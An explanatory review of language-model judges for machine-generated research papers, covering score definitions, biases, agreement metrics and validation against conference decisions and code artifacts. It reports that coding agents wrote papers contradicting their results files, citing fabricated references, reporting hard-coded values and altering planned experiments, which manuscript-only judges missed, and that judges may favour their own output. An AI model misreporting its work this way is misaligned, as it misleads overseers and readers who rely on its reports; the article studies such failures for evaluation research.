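# Language models as judges of machine-generated research: compliance, novelty and writing-quality scores, their biases and their calibration

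## What a language-model judge is and what its three scores claim to measure

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. In the last few years, researchers have used such judges on full papers, ideas, research questions and literature reviews written by other language models (generated research, for short). Three scores are common. A compliance score is meant to measure how far a paper did what its task required, a novelty score its originality relative to existing work, and a writing-quality score its clarity, structure and expression. Developers use these scores to rank their systems, often when people have read only a fraction of the papers, so it matters whether the scores measure what their names suggest.

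### Where the papers come from, and why machines grade them

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called The AI Scientist. A user names a subfield of machine learning. The system proposes ideas and searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to drop those too close to published work. It then writes and runs the experiment code, plots the results, and fills in a conference template section by section. The simpler of its two versions, which starts from code a person supplies, costs roughly $10 to $15 per paper.

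Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler setup in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They gave each of three off-the-shelf coding agents a topic, such as computer vision, and some short guidelines. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it search the web and write and run code. The agents produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

Other projects start from a task. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a scientific paper with its code and data, and a follow-up direction that one of the paper's authors proposed. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), physicists wrote briefs like those a lab head might give at the start of a project.

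Papers this cheap to generate pile up faster than experts can read them. You and colleagues collected 4,364 attempts at their 56 tasks, and their experts audited 168 by hand. *Into the Unknown* reports 135 submissions that took about 1,943 hours to generate and 63 hours to grade by machine, or 28 minutes of grading each. Another reason to use a model as judge is that much of this research addresses questions nobody has answered yet, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, there is no reference solution to compare a submission against. You and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their physicists had already done the underlying research and could write scripts to check the numbers, but the scripts don't assess whether the manuscript argues its case well.

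### How a judge produces a score

The method predates most of these systems. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its usual name and an early systematic test, on chat assistants rather than research. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, picked the better of two answers to open-ended questions. Excluding ties, it agreed with human graders 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues argued for the method because it scales and because the judge explains each verdict.

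They also found that, on a small set of maths problems, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it first worked out its own solution and then graded against that solution, the failures fell to 3 of 20. To do the same for a research paper, a judge would have to carry out the project before grading it, which no ordinary judge does.

A judge's prompt typically contains a role, the criteria, a scale, the text and the format for the reply. Yamada and colleagues' Automated Reviewer is a fairly standard example. Its prompt tells the model to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious machine-learning venue, then gives it the review guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and the paper's text. The model returns scores for soundness, presentation, contribution, confidence and overall merit, along with lists of strengths and weaknesses and a decision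 to accept or reject. The written reasons help a person check the verdict, but they come from the same model as the scores and can contain the same mistakes.

Some judges instead work through rubric items, which are narrow questions answered separately. You et al. divide their items into blockers, which a paper must satisfy, and non-blockers, which earn 0, 1 or 2 points multiplied by a weight from 1 to 10. The final score is the weighted points as a percentage of the maximum, or zero if any blocker or numerical check fails. For example, if a rubric has two non-blockers, a paper that passes every check and blocker, with full marks on the item of weight 10 and half marks on the item of weight 5, earns 25 of 30 possible points, a score of 83.

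In standalone scoring, the judge grades each text separately on a fixed scale. In comparative scoring, it sees two or more texts together and scores or ranks them. In *MIRAI* (2026), for example, the judge sees two titles and abstracts side by side, rates each from 1 to 10 for novelty, technical quality, significance and clarity, and then picks a winner or declares a tie. Comparison can pick up differences too small to change a score on a fixed scale, but a poor text can still win if the others are worse. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of texts, so 117 papers make 6,786 pairs. Standalone scoring takes less computation, though Zheng and colleagues expected its absolute scores to shift more when the judge model changes. Some studies use both methods. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), four judge models first score each of 70 research proposals separately on six 1–5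 scales, then rank the proposals that address the same question.

**One judge or a panel.** *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) argues for using a panel of different models instead of a single judge. Zhang and colleagues had all three of their agents review every paper, for 351 reviews in total. Yamada and colleagues instead sample five reviews from one model with the same prompt, then have that model merge them in the role of area chair, the senior reviewer who decides whether to accept a paper. Repeated runs average out random variation, but they don't reduce a bias that the model shows every time. A panel reduces such a bias only if its members are biased in different directions.

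In manuscript-only review, the judge sees only the paper, while in artifact-aware review it can also inspect the code, data and logs behind it. Yamada and colleagues limited their reviewer to the manuscript to match how human reviewers usually work. By contrast, You and colleagues used artifact-aware review, because a judge can't tell from the PDF alone whether an agent invented a result or really searched the literature. Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of review on the same papers and gave their artifact-aware reviewers read-only access so that they couldn't alter the evidence.

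### What would make each score correct

Compliance is the best grounded of the three scores because it can be checked against a stated requirement. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientist who proposed each follow-up also said what a successful one would have to establish. The team turned those conditions into a tree of narrow questions, and the agents knew the conditions before they began. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that the judge marks each question pass, fail or undetermined, with a written justification and pointers to the evidence, so a person who doubts a verdict can check it. A compliance score covers only the requirements that someone thought to write down.

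Novelty is harder to judge. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which an idea departs from existing knowledge or established patterns, and distinguishes it from value, which is whether the idea is correct, feasible or useful. By that definition, whether a novelty score is right depends on the existing literature, so one would expect a judge to consult it. The Automated Reviewer, however, runs no literature search and relies on what its underlying model retained from training, which can't include papers that appeared afterwards.

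Even a search that found all prior work would not settle how different a research question must be to count as novel. A question can fill a real gap and still be a small tweak to the paper before it, which is how experts in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) described many machine-written questions. Zhang and colleagues left novelty out of their human inspection because they regard it as inherently subjective, unlike whether a reported number matches the results file. Calling novelty inherently subjective seems slightly too strong, since whether anyone has done the work before is a matter of fact. The subjective part is how large a difference should count.

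The standard for a writing-quality score is whether a competent reader in the field would find the paper easy to follow. The prompt in *NanoResearch* (2026) covers readability, organization, clarity of motivation, scientific tone and academic convention on a 1–10 scale. The lowest scores are for text that is hard to follow and badly structured, and the highest are for drafts close to submission quality. But the description of the top band also includes academic credibility, which could easily lead a judge to grade the science, so the "writing" score may partly reflect scientific quality.

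The same paper can score high on one measure and low on another. Suppose a task calls for running a known experiment on a second dataset, and an agent does exactly that and reports it in clear prose. The paper should score high on compliance and writing quality, and near the minimum on novelty. If another agent ignored the required dataset, pursued an original idea and described it badly, its scores would be roughly the opposite.

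Real gradings show similar gaps. In *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one judge scored example papers from five systems without being told which system wrote each paper. Papers from the simplest system, a single model prompted to write the code and the paper directly, got 7.3 out of 10 for clarity and 2.5 for novelty. The developers of a rival system ran the comparison, and nothing besides the judge's scoring supports either number, so the result shows that the judge distinguishes clarity from novelty but not that it scores either one correctly. In the artifact-aware reviews that Zhang and colleagues collected, Anthropic's Claude Code led on novelty and significance while OpenAI's Codex led on reproducibility and on the integrity of results and references, so which agent did better research depends on the score used.

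### Three biases

Position bias is a change in a comparative judge's verdict caused by the order of the texts. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so for 24%. One remedy is to run both orders and count a win only when the same text wins twice.

Length bias is a change in score caused by length when the content is no better or worse. The 2023 test for it padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of their own lists. Two of the three judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and the third, GPT-4, did so 9% of the time. Some prompts, including *MIRAI*'s, now include an instruction not to reward length, but whether a judge follows it has to be measured.

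A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own output higher than equally good text from another source. The comparison has to hold quality fixed because a strong model may prefer its own answers for being better. Compared with human graders, GPT-4 favored its own answers by 10 percentage points and Claude-v1 by 25, but Zheng and colleagues declined to call this a bias because they had too little data and no easy way to control for quality. All these rates come from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current judges.

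### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of texts on which both give the same verdict. It can make a judge look much better than it is when one verdict is much more common than the other.

Take 100 papers. The judge accepts 80, the humans accept 80, and they agree on 70:

| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
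|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 65 | 15 |
| Judge rejects | 15 | 5 |

Seventy percent sounds respectable. But two raters who each accepted 80% of papers at random would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement from chance alone. Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters after removing the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

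Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that accepted every paper would have agreed with the humans 80% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

Balanced accuracy deals with the same problem by treating the human verdicts as the truth and averaging two rates. Sensitivity is the share of good papers that the judge passes, here 65 of 80, or 0.81. Specificity is the share of bad papers that it fails, here 5 of 20, or 0.25. The average is 0.53, compared with 0.5 for coin-flipping.

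For scores on a scale, rather than yes-or-no verdicts, the usual measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Correlation ignores any constant offset, so a judge that gave every paper exactly two points more than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them but still accept papers that they would reject.

Human reviewers don't come close to a kappa of 1 either. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In the counts that Yamada and colleagues reproduce, both committees accepted 99 papers, both rejected 462, and they split on 203. They agreed on 73% of the papers, compared with 61% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.31.

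## Overall review scores checked against conference decisions

The most common test of a judge uses human-written papers that a conference has already accepted or rejected. Researchers run the judge on the papers without showing it the decisions, then count how often its verdict matches. They mostly use papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its decisions on both accepted and rejected papers. Yamada and colleagues tested their Automated Reviewer this way and used the result to support a large claim about generated papers.

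### How the Automated Reviewer reaches a verdict

The reviewer runs on o4-mini, a low-cost OpenAI reasoning model. It receives only the raw text of the PDF, without the figures, and gives overall scores from 1 to 10. The model writes five reviews and then merges them as area chair, under instructions to be critical and cautious, look for consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. The verdict is the decision in the merged review and isn't calculated by a fixed formula such as a majority vote.

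Yamada and colleagues compared several alternatives before settling on this setup, and the comparisons reveal how easily strictness moves.

 

When o4-mini reviewed each paper once, it accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 15% of those that ICLR had accepted. Adding an instruction to reject when uncertain changed those figures to 18% and 41%, while an instruction to accept when uncertain changed them to 88% and 0%. The instruction to reject when uncertain barely changed balanced accuracy (0.73 against 0.72), so it made the judge stricter but no better at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. The acceptance rate from such a judge therefore depends partly on one sentence of its prompt. Changing the model had just as large an effect. GPT-4o accepted 3% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 88% of those it had accepted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly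 the reverse.

### Results before and after the knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. The model behind the reviewer could have seen the decisions on papers from 2017 to 2024 during training, but not those on papers from 2025. Yamada and colleagues report the two groups separately, beside figures for human reviewers:

| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
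|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 52% | 17% |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 17% | 52% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of papers accepted by the reviewer that the conference also accepted. AUC is the probability that the reviewer ranks a randomly chosen paper the conference accepted above a randomly chosen one it rejected, so random ranking gives 0.5.

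The human figures come from the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran as the conference's program chairs and describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They chose the papers at random and didn't tell either committee that another was reviewing the same paper. They put the disagreement at 23%, rather than the 27% in Yamada and colleagues' counts, because they include 118 withdrawn papers. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. In an earlier run of the experiment, on 170 of the 1,678 submissions to the 2014 conference, that figure was 49.5% (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

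For the table, Yamada and colleagues treat one committee's decisions as correct and score the other committee's decisions against them. They conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people, which is true for balanced accuracy. They also report that it beats people on F1, but that result is much less impressive than it sounds.

For any reviewer, F1 rises with the share of good papers in the pool. ICLR had accepted about 35% of the 2017–2024 papers in the test and 44% of the 2025 ones. A reviewer that accepted every paper would get an F1 of 0.52 on the older papers and 0.61 on the newer ones, both above the human committee's 0.49. The NeurIPS committees accepted only 27% of their papers. If the Automated Reviewer kept its error rates on a pool like that, its F1 would be about 0.54 with the older error rates and 0.51 with the 2025 ones, and it would lose most of its lead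 over the human committee. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two pools could explain the gap.

The last two columns matter more for generated research. The human committee mostly erred by rejecting papers that the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer mostly errs by accepting papers that ICLR had rejected. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and ten deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones, while a human committee would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.66, but most people who want to know whether a system's accepted papers are good would prefer the human committee.

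Other developers have used the same design on easier or smaller samples. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports 73.7% accuracy on 100 ICLR 2025 papers, half of them accepted. But the sample left out borderline cases, since the rejected papers all had official scores of 4 or below and the accepted ones 6 or above. *AI-Researcher* (2025), which presents another paper-writing system, tested six judge models on 32 pairs of ICLR papers. The best model picked the better paper in 29 pairs and the worst in 21. With so few pairs, the best model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

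### From human papers to generated ones

After validating the reviewer on human papers, Yamada and colleagues used it to score papers that The AI Scientist wrote with different underlying models. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose with the computing budget for each paper. Yamada and colleagues write that the trend across models "strongly implies" that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable.

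Sakana AI, the company where several of them work, makes stronger claims in its announcement. It calls the trend a "clear scaling law" and says the reviewer is as reliable as humans on "newly written AI papers". That phrase could mean papers about AI or papers written by AI. The validation supports only the first reading, because it used papers written by people.

The samples behind the trend are small. Each point averages three papers for the version of the system that starts from supplied code and six for the version that doesn't, and in both cases the papers come from three ideas. In the test of computing budgets, the 30 scores at each point come from five reviews of each of six papers. Repeated reviews share the judge's biases, so error bars that treat the scores as 30 separate observations are probably too narrow.

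The scores also fall in a range that the validation barely covers. In one set of experiments, on diffusion models (a method for generating data such as images), average scores for the underlying models ran from 1.3 to 3.0 out of 10, and no paper scored above 4. Comparing scores with ICLR decisions tests whether the reviewer can separate papers on either side of a conference's acceptance line, not whether a paper scoring 3.0 is better than one scoring 2.6. Yamada and colleagues also put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and GPT-4o second after looking through the papers themselves, which gives the ranking some support, but they don't describe that inspection as blind.

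Clear prose and a full set of experiments may be weaker evidence of good research in generated papers than in human ones. People who write a clear, thorough paper have usually also done the work competently, but a language model can write an equally clear paper around a failed experiment. If newer models write better, a judge that relies on these cues will raise its scores whether or not the research has improved. The research probably has improved somewhat, since newer models are much better at coding, but the scores can't show how much of the rise comes from better research.

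For the one outside check in the Nature paper, the team picked three generated papers from a larger set and submitted them to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions. The workshop's reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which. One paper averaged 6.33 and would probably have been accepted, while the other two fell short. With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three below the standard for a main conference, and the team's own researchers agreed. With a prompt adapted to a workshop, it rated only the 6.33 paper above the standard. This is encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would have matched the workshop result a third of the time.

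*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger check at a 2025 conference that required an AI system as the main author of each paper. The organizers built three judges and refined their shared instructions until the judges' scores tracked human scores on ICLR papers as closely as possible. They then ran the judges on 253 submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were therefore almost two points apart on machine-written papers, despite sharing instructions tuned on human-written ones. The paper doesn't give matching averages for the ICLR papers, so the judges may have differed just as much there.

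Human experts then scored the 79 papers with the highest average machine scores. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favorable results. No expert scored the other 174 papers, so these figures don't measure how many good papers the judges screened out. Selecting papers for their high machine scores also tends to exaggerate how generous the judges are.

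### A predictor that reads only the title and abstract

*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found that a simple model trained on only titles and abstracts predicted human review scores better than a language-model reviewer that read whole papers. On a sample of ICLR 2024 papers, the simple model's predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.33, compared with 0.16 for the 2024 version of The AI Scientist's reviewer, which predates the one built on o4-mini. A single human reviewer's scores correlated with the average of the others at 0.41. In picking the higher-scoring of two papers, the simple model was right about 58% of the time and a different language-model reviewer about 55%.

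The predictor cannot check whether a paper's results are correct. An analysis found that phrases announcing strong results, such as a speedup over the best existing systems, consistently raised its prediction. Human review scores can therefore be partly predicted from how an abstract presents its results, and a system that generates papers can put such phrases in any abstract. The predictor also did no better than chance at picking the higher-scoring paper when it was trained on several conferences together.

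Some later judges have done better than the predictor. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, ran three models on 50 ICLR 2026 submissions. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.62. With a sample of 50, the margin of error runs from roughly 0.41 to 0.77, all of it above the predictor's 0.33. The other two models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, showed no significant correlation.

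Results elsewhere are weaker. *Paper Circle* (2026) tested openly downloadable models on 50 ICLR 2024 papers and found correlations generally below 0.25. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), one machine-reviewing method correlated with human scores at 0.36 on NeurIPS 2024 papers and 0.17 on papers from ICML 2025, another large machine-learning conference. The comparison with the 2025 study is rough because these studies used different papers. It seems that the best recent models beat the title-and-abstract predictor but many judges in use do not.

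A judge can rank papers well and still score them far too high. In the test by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's scores averaged 6.8 and the humans' averaged 4.3. GPT-5's scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by 0.87 points, compared with 1.53 for the humans. At Agents4Science, however, GPT-5 was the harshest of the three judges. The two tests used different papers, scales and prompts, and the experiments with o4-mini show how much a prompt can change a judge's strictness.

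Conversely, a model's scores can be close to human ones but separate accepted from rejected papers only moderately well. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how closely each reviewer's score matched the average human score for the same paper, across 504 ICLR 2026 papers, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 0.882 and a single human got 0.835. A judge can do well on this measure by giving nearly every paper a middling score, so the model's higher result doesn't necessarily mean it reviews better than a human. The same model had an AUC of 0.71 at separating accepted from rejected papers.

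### How three 2026 models compare with human reviewers

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, looked beyond the accept-or-reject decision. They describe a sample of 300 ICLR 2026 papers: 100 that the conference rejected, 100 that it accepted as posters, and 100 that it chose for talks, known as orals, which go to a small fraction of accepted papers. They matched the three groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision from the PDFs. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then each reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions and without web access. The median ratings were:

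| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none separated posters from orals. Gemini gave higher scores throughout, including an 8 for 16 rejected papers, which the rating scale defines as a good paper to accept. Ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude were close to the human ratings for rejected papers and posters but lower for orals. None of the models used the top or bottom of the scale, though human reviewers used both.

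The published test statistics fit a sample of about 150 papers better than the stated 300. If the tests covered 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, the statistics correspond to AUCs of about 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the human ratings. The human AUC is not a fair target for the models, because the conference based its decisions partly on those ratings. The models' AUCs are also somewhat inflated, since orals made up half of the intended accepted group and should be easier than posters to tell from rejected papers.

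Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also sorted the weaknesses that each reviewer listed into 14 themes. Many themes appeared in both human and model reviews, including doubts about theory, clarity and novelty. Model reviews more often mentioned missing comparisons with existing methods, while human reviews more often mentioned computing costs. A model's rating can therefore match a human's even when their reviews list different weaknesses.

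### What conference decisions cannot validate

Human decisions are a noisy standard, and that noise may explain some apparent failures of judges, such as the missing distinction between posters and orals. In the NeurIPS experiment, one committee picked 29 papers for talks or other special presentation and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only 3. A judge that can't reproduce such choices may be missing very little. Many disagreements over acceptance were also mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about the papers on which the committees disagreed, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement.

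Noise in review scores also limits how well even a perfect judge could do. The average scores from the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.59. If each average is the paper's real merit plus an independent error, a judge that measured merit exactly would correlate with one committee's average at √0.59, or about 0.77. GPT-5's 0.62 looks fairly good against that ceiling, though it comes from another conference and a small sample. Committees can also share a preference that has little to do with merit, such as one for large benchmark improvements. In the two-committee experiment, a shared preference shows up as agreement, and a judge that learned it would look more accurate.

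The Automated Reviewer's accuracy may also be inflated if its training data covered the papers it was tested on. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66 on the 2025 papers, which came after the training cutoff. The drop is within the margins of error, and Yamada and colleagues conclude that contamination had at most a minimal effect. That seems reasonable, although the 2025 papers also differed in how many ICLR had accepted. The 2025 figure is the one to use for generated papers, because a model's training data can't include anything about a paper that another system has just written.

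The PDFs are a separate source of leakage. Fichtl and colleagues point out that the public archive of ICLR papers doesn't preserve the versions reviewers first saw, and that the dataset Yamada and colleagues used contains papers already revised in response to reviews. A judge that reads those versions is grading papers after some of their faults have been fixed. Fichtl and colleagues avoided this by downloading the submissions before the revised versions appeared.

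Agreement on verdicts also doesn't show that the judge has good reasons. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but its correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms and pairs of humans in 3%, so a panel of three models probably provides less independent evidence than three people would. These papers were also written by humans, and the AI reviewers could open the code that came with many of them.

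Matching conference decisions doesn't validate a judge's separate scores on the same form. In the human reviews that *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* analyzed, every score except the reviewer's confidence correlated positively with the overall score, and clarity and impact did so most strongly. A judge could therefore predict many decisions from clarity alone, even if its novelty scores were worthless. Testing a novelty score requires comparing it with human judgments of novelty. *Paper Circle* compared separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution with the human ones, and those correlations were also weak. Compliance scores can't be checked this way because ICLR reviewers do not grade papers against an assigned task.

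## What scores miss when the judge sees only the manuscript

A generated manuscript can describe an experiment that the system ran differently or never ran. Conference reviewers usually judge the manuscript and rarely check it against what was run, so a model judge can match their decisions without being able to detect a discrepancy. In *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026) want software engineering reviewers to give more weight to code and data, because polished writing is now a weaker sign of rigor. Papers reporting entirely invented research can also get past model reviewers. Several teams have therefore had graders open the code, results files and logs behind generated papers.

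### Three evaluations of the same papers

Zhang and colleagues call their setup ResearchArena. Their three agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, producing the 117 papers. Five topics, such as compiler optimization, needed only ordinary processors, and the other eight, such as computer vision, a graphics processor (GPU).

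For the manuscript-only evaluation, the team used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free website. According to Jiang and Ng in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, it converts the PDF to text, searches for related papers and summarizes the most relevant ones. It then writes a review and scores seven qualities, including originality, soundness and clarity. A linear regression fitted to 150 ICLR 2025 submissions combines the seven scores into an overall score. On 147 other submissions, the correlation between the overall score and a single human reviewer's score was 0.42, about the same as the 0.41 between two human reviewers. The overall score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.75.

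In the artifact-aware evaluation, the three agents reviewed papers under a shared guideline. They had to compare every number in the paper's tables with the results file, check that the logs showed real training runs, and confirm that the code implemented the method in the paper. A nonexistent reference or a number that contradicted the results file meant automatic rejection. Reviewers could give only even scores from 0 to 10, and acceptance required an 8.

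Finally, two members of the research team inspected each paper together, with its artifacts and all the machine reviews in front of them.

### The manuscript-only scores

The team also ran the Stanford reviewer on 200 ICLR 2025 papers and on 102 papers from FARS, an automated research system made by the company Analemma.

| | Mean score | Reviews that recommend acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR papers, accepted | 5.59 | 76% |
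| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% |
| ICLR papers, rejected | 5.34 | 52% |
| FARS | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% |

The AI reviewer's mean score for Claude Code's papers falls between its means for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers. That gap is only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 in human reviewers' scores for the same 200 human papers. A larger gap in the human scores is expected, because the conference's decisions drew on them, but 0.25 is also small compared with how much the AI reviewer's scores vary within each group. If the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, the AI reviewer's AUC for distinguishing accepted from rejected papers is about 0.60, well below the 0.75 that Jiang and Ng report. Claude Code's mean score is therefore weak evidence that its papers are as good as typical ICLR submissions.

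The last column comes from the text of the reviews. The website gives no accept-or-reject decision, so Zhang and colleagues read each review and labeled its recommendation, counting phrases such as "borderline accept" as acceptance. On this measure Claude Code's papers did worse than the rejected ICLR papers, despite their higher mean score, so a review's score and its text can evidently disagree.

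Some high scores went to papers that were open about how little work they involved. One Codex paper, described in its title as a pilot with 12 test items, got 6.3, tied for the highest manuscript score of the 117. The team noticed that both kinds of machine review gave credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers would not count as a strength.

### What the code and logs revealed

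Average scores fell in the artifact-aware reviews, by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. The best paper averaged 6.0, so none came close to the required 8. The team's own inspection found these problems:

| Share of each agent's 39 papers | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts its artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
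| Experiments too limited for the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The first two rows cover more than outright invention. A paper counted as contradicting its artifacts if its numbers differed from the results file or if it described settings or components that were not in the code. The reference category includes real papers cited with wrong details. Codex's rates are low partly because it tended to run narrow experiments and describe them as pilots.

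Some of the worst papers looked fine in manuscript form. Kimi Code's highest manuscript score, 5.3, went to a paper on privacy in compressed models, but all three artifact-aware reviewers gave that paper 0, the score for trivial, wrong or fabricated work. Another Kimi Code paper reported results that came from values written into the code, not from running the model. The Stanford reviewer gave it 4.4, slightly above Kimi Code's average, and the artifact-aware reviewers gave it 2.7.

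Across each agent's 39 papers, the manuscript-only and artifact-aware scores are weakly correlated at best. The correlation, calculated from the published scores for individual papers, is about 0.24 for Claude Code, 0.1 for Codex and zero for Kimi Code, and none of these is distinguishable from zero. The artifact-aware scores are coarse, which probably lowers the correlations somewhat. Still, the manuscript score is a poor guide to which of an agent's papers will hold up when a judge inspects the files.

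The gap between manuscript-only and artifact-aware scores was larger on GPU topics for all three agents. Kimi Code's GPU papers scored 0.20 higher than its other papers when the judge saw only the manuscript, and 0.50 lower when it also saw the artifacts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents write better-looking papers in these well-established fields but find the experiments harder to run correctly. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since Codex's artifact-aware scores differed by only 0.03 between GPU and other topics.

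### How much depended on the reviewer

An appendix breaks down the artifact-aware scores by who reviewed whom:

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Across all papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. These differences are much larger than the drop in scores when reviewers could see the artifacts. Every score in Kimi Code's row is higher than the Stanford reviewer's average for the same papers, so if Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, access to the artifacts would have appeared to raise scores.

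The two evaluations also used different models and instructions, so the drops of 0.42 to 0.86 points don't isolate the effect of access to the artifacts. The mismatch rates are better evidence because they are based on specific contradictions that anyone can check in the released files.

Claude Code and Codex each gave their own papers the highest average, while Kimi Code gave its own the lowest. The team attributes most of this pattern to differences in severity rather than self-preference. Kimi Code, which had no stake in the comparison between the other two, put Claude Code's papers 0.5 points ahead of Codex's. Claude Code put its own papers ahead by a similar 0.6, but Codex put its own ahead by 1.0. The averages can't show whether Codex favored its own work or gave heavy weight to integrity, where its papers really were better.

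### The same judge with and without the files

A cleaner test of access keeps the judge fixed and changes only what it sees. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran such a test on projects from two automated research systems, The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, using misleading metrics, and reporting only the experiments that did best on the test data. For each flaw they assembled 200 cases, half of which had it. The table shows how often the model was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

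| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

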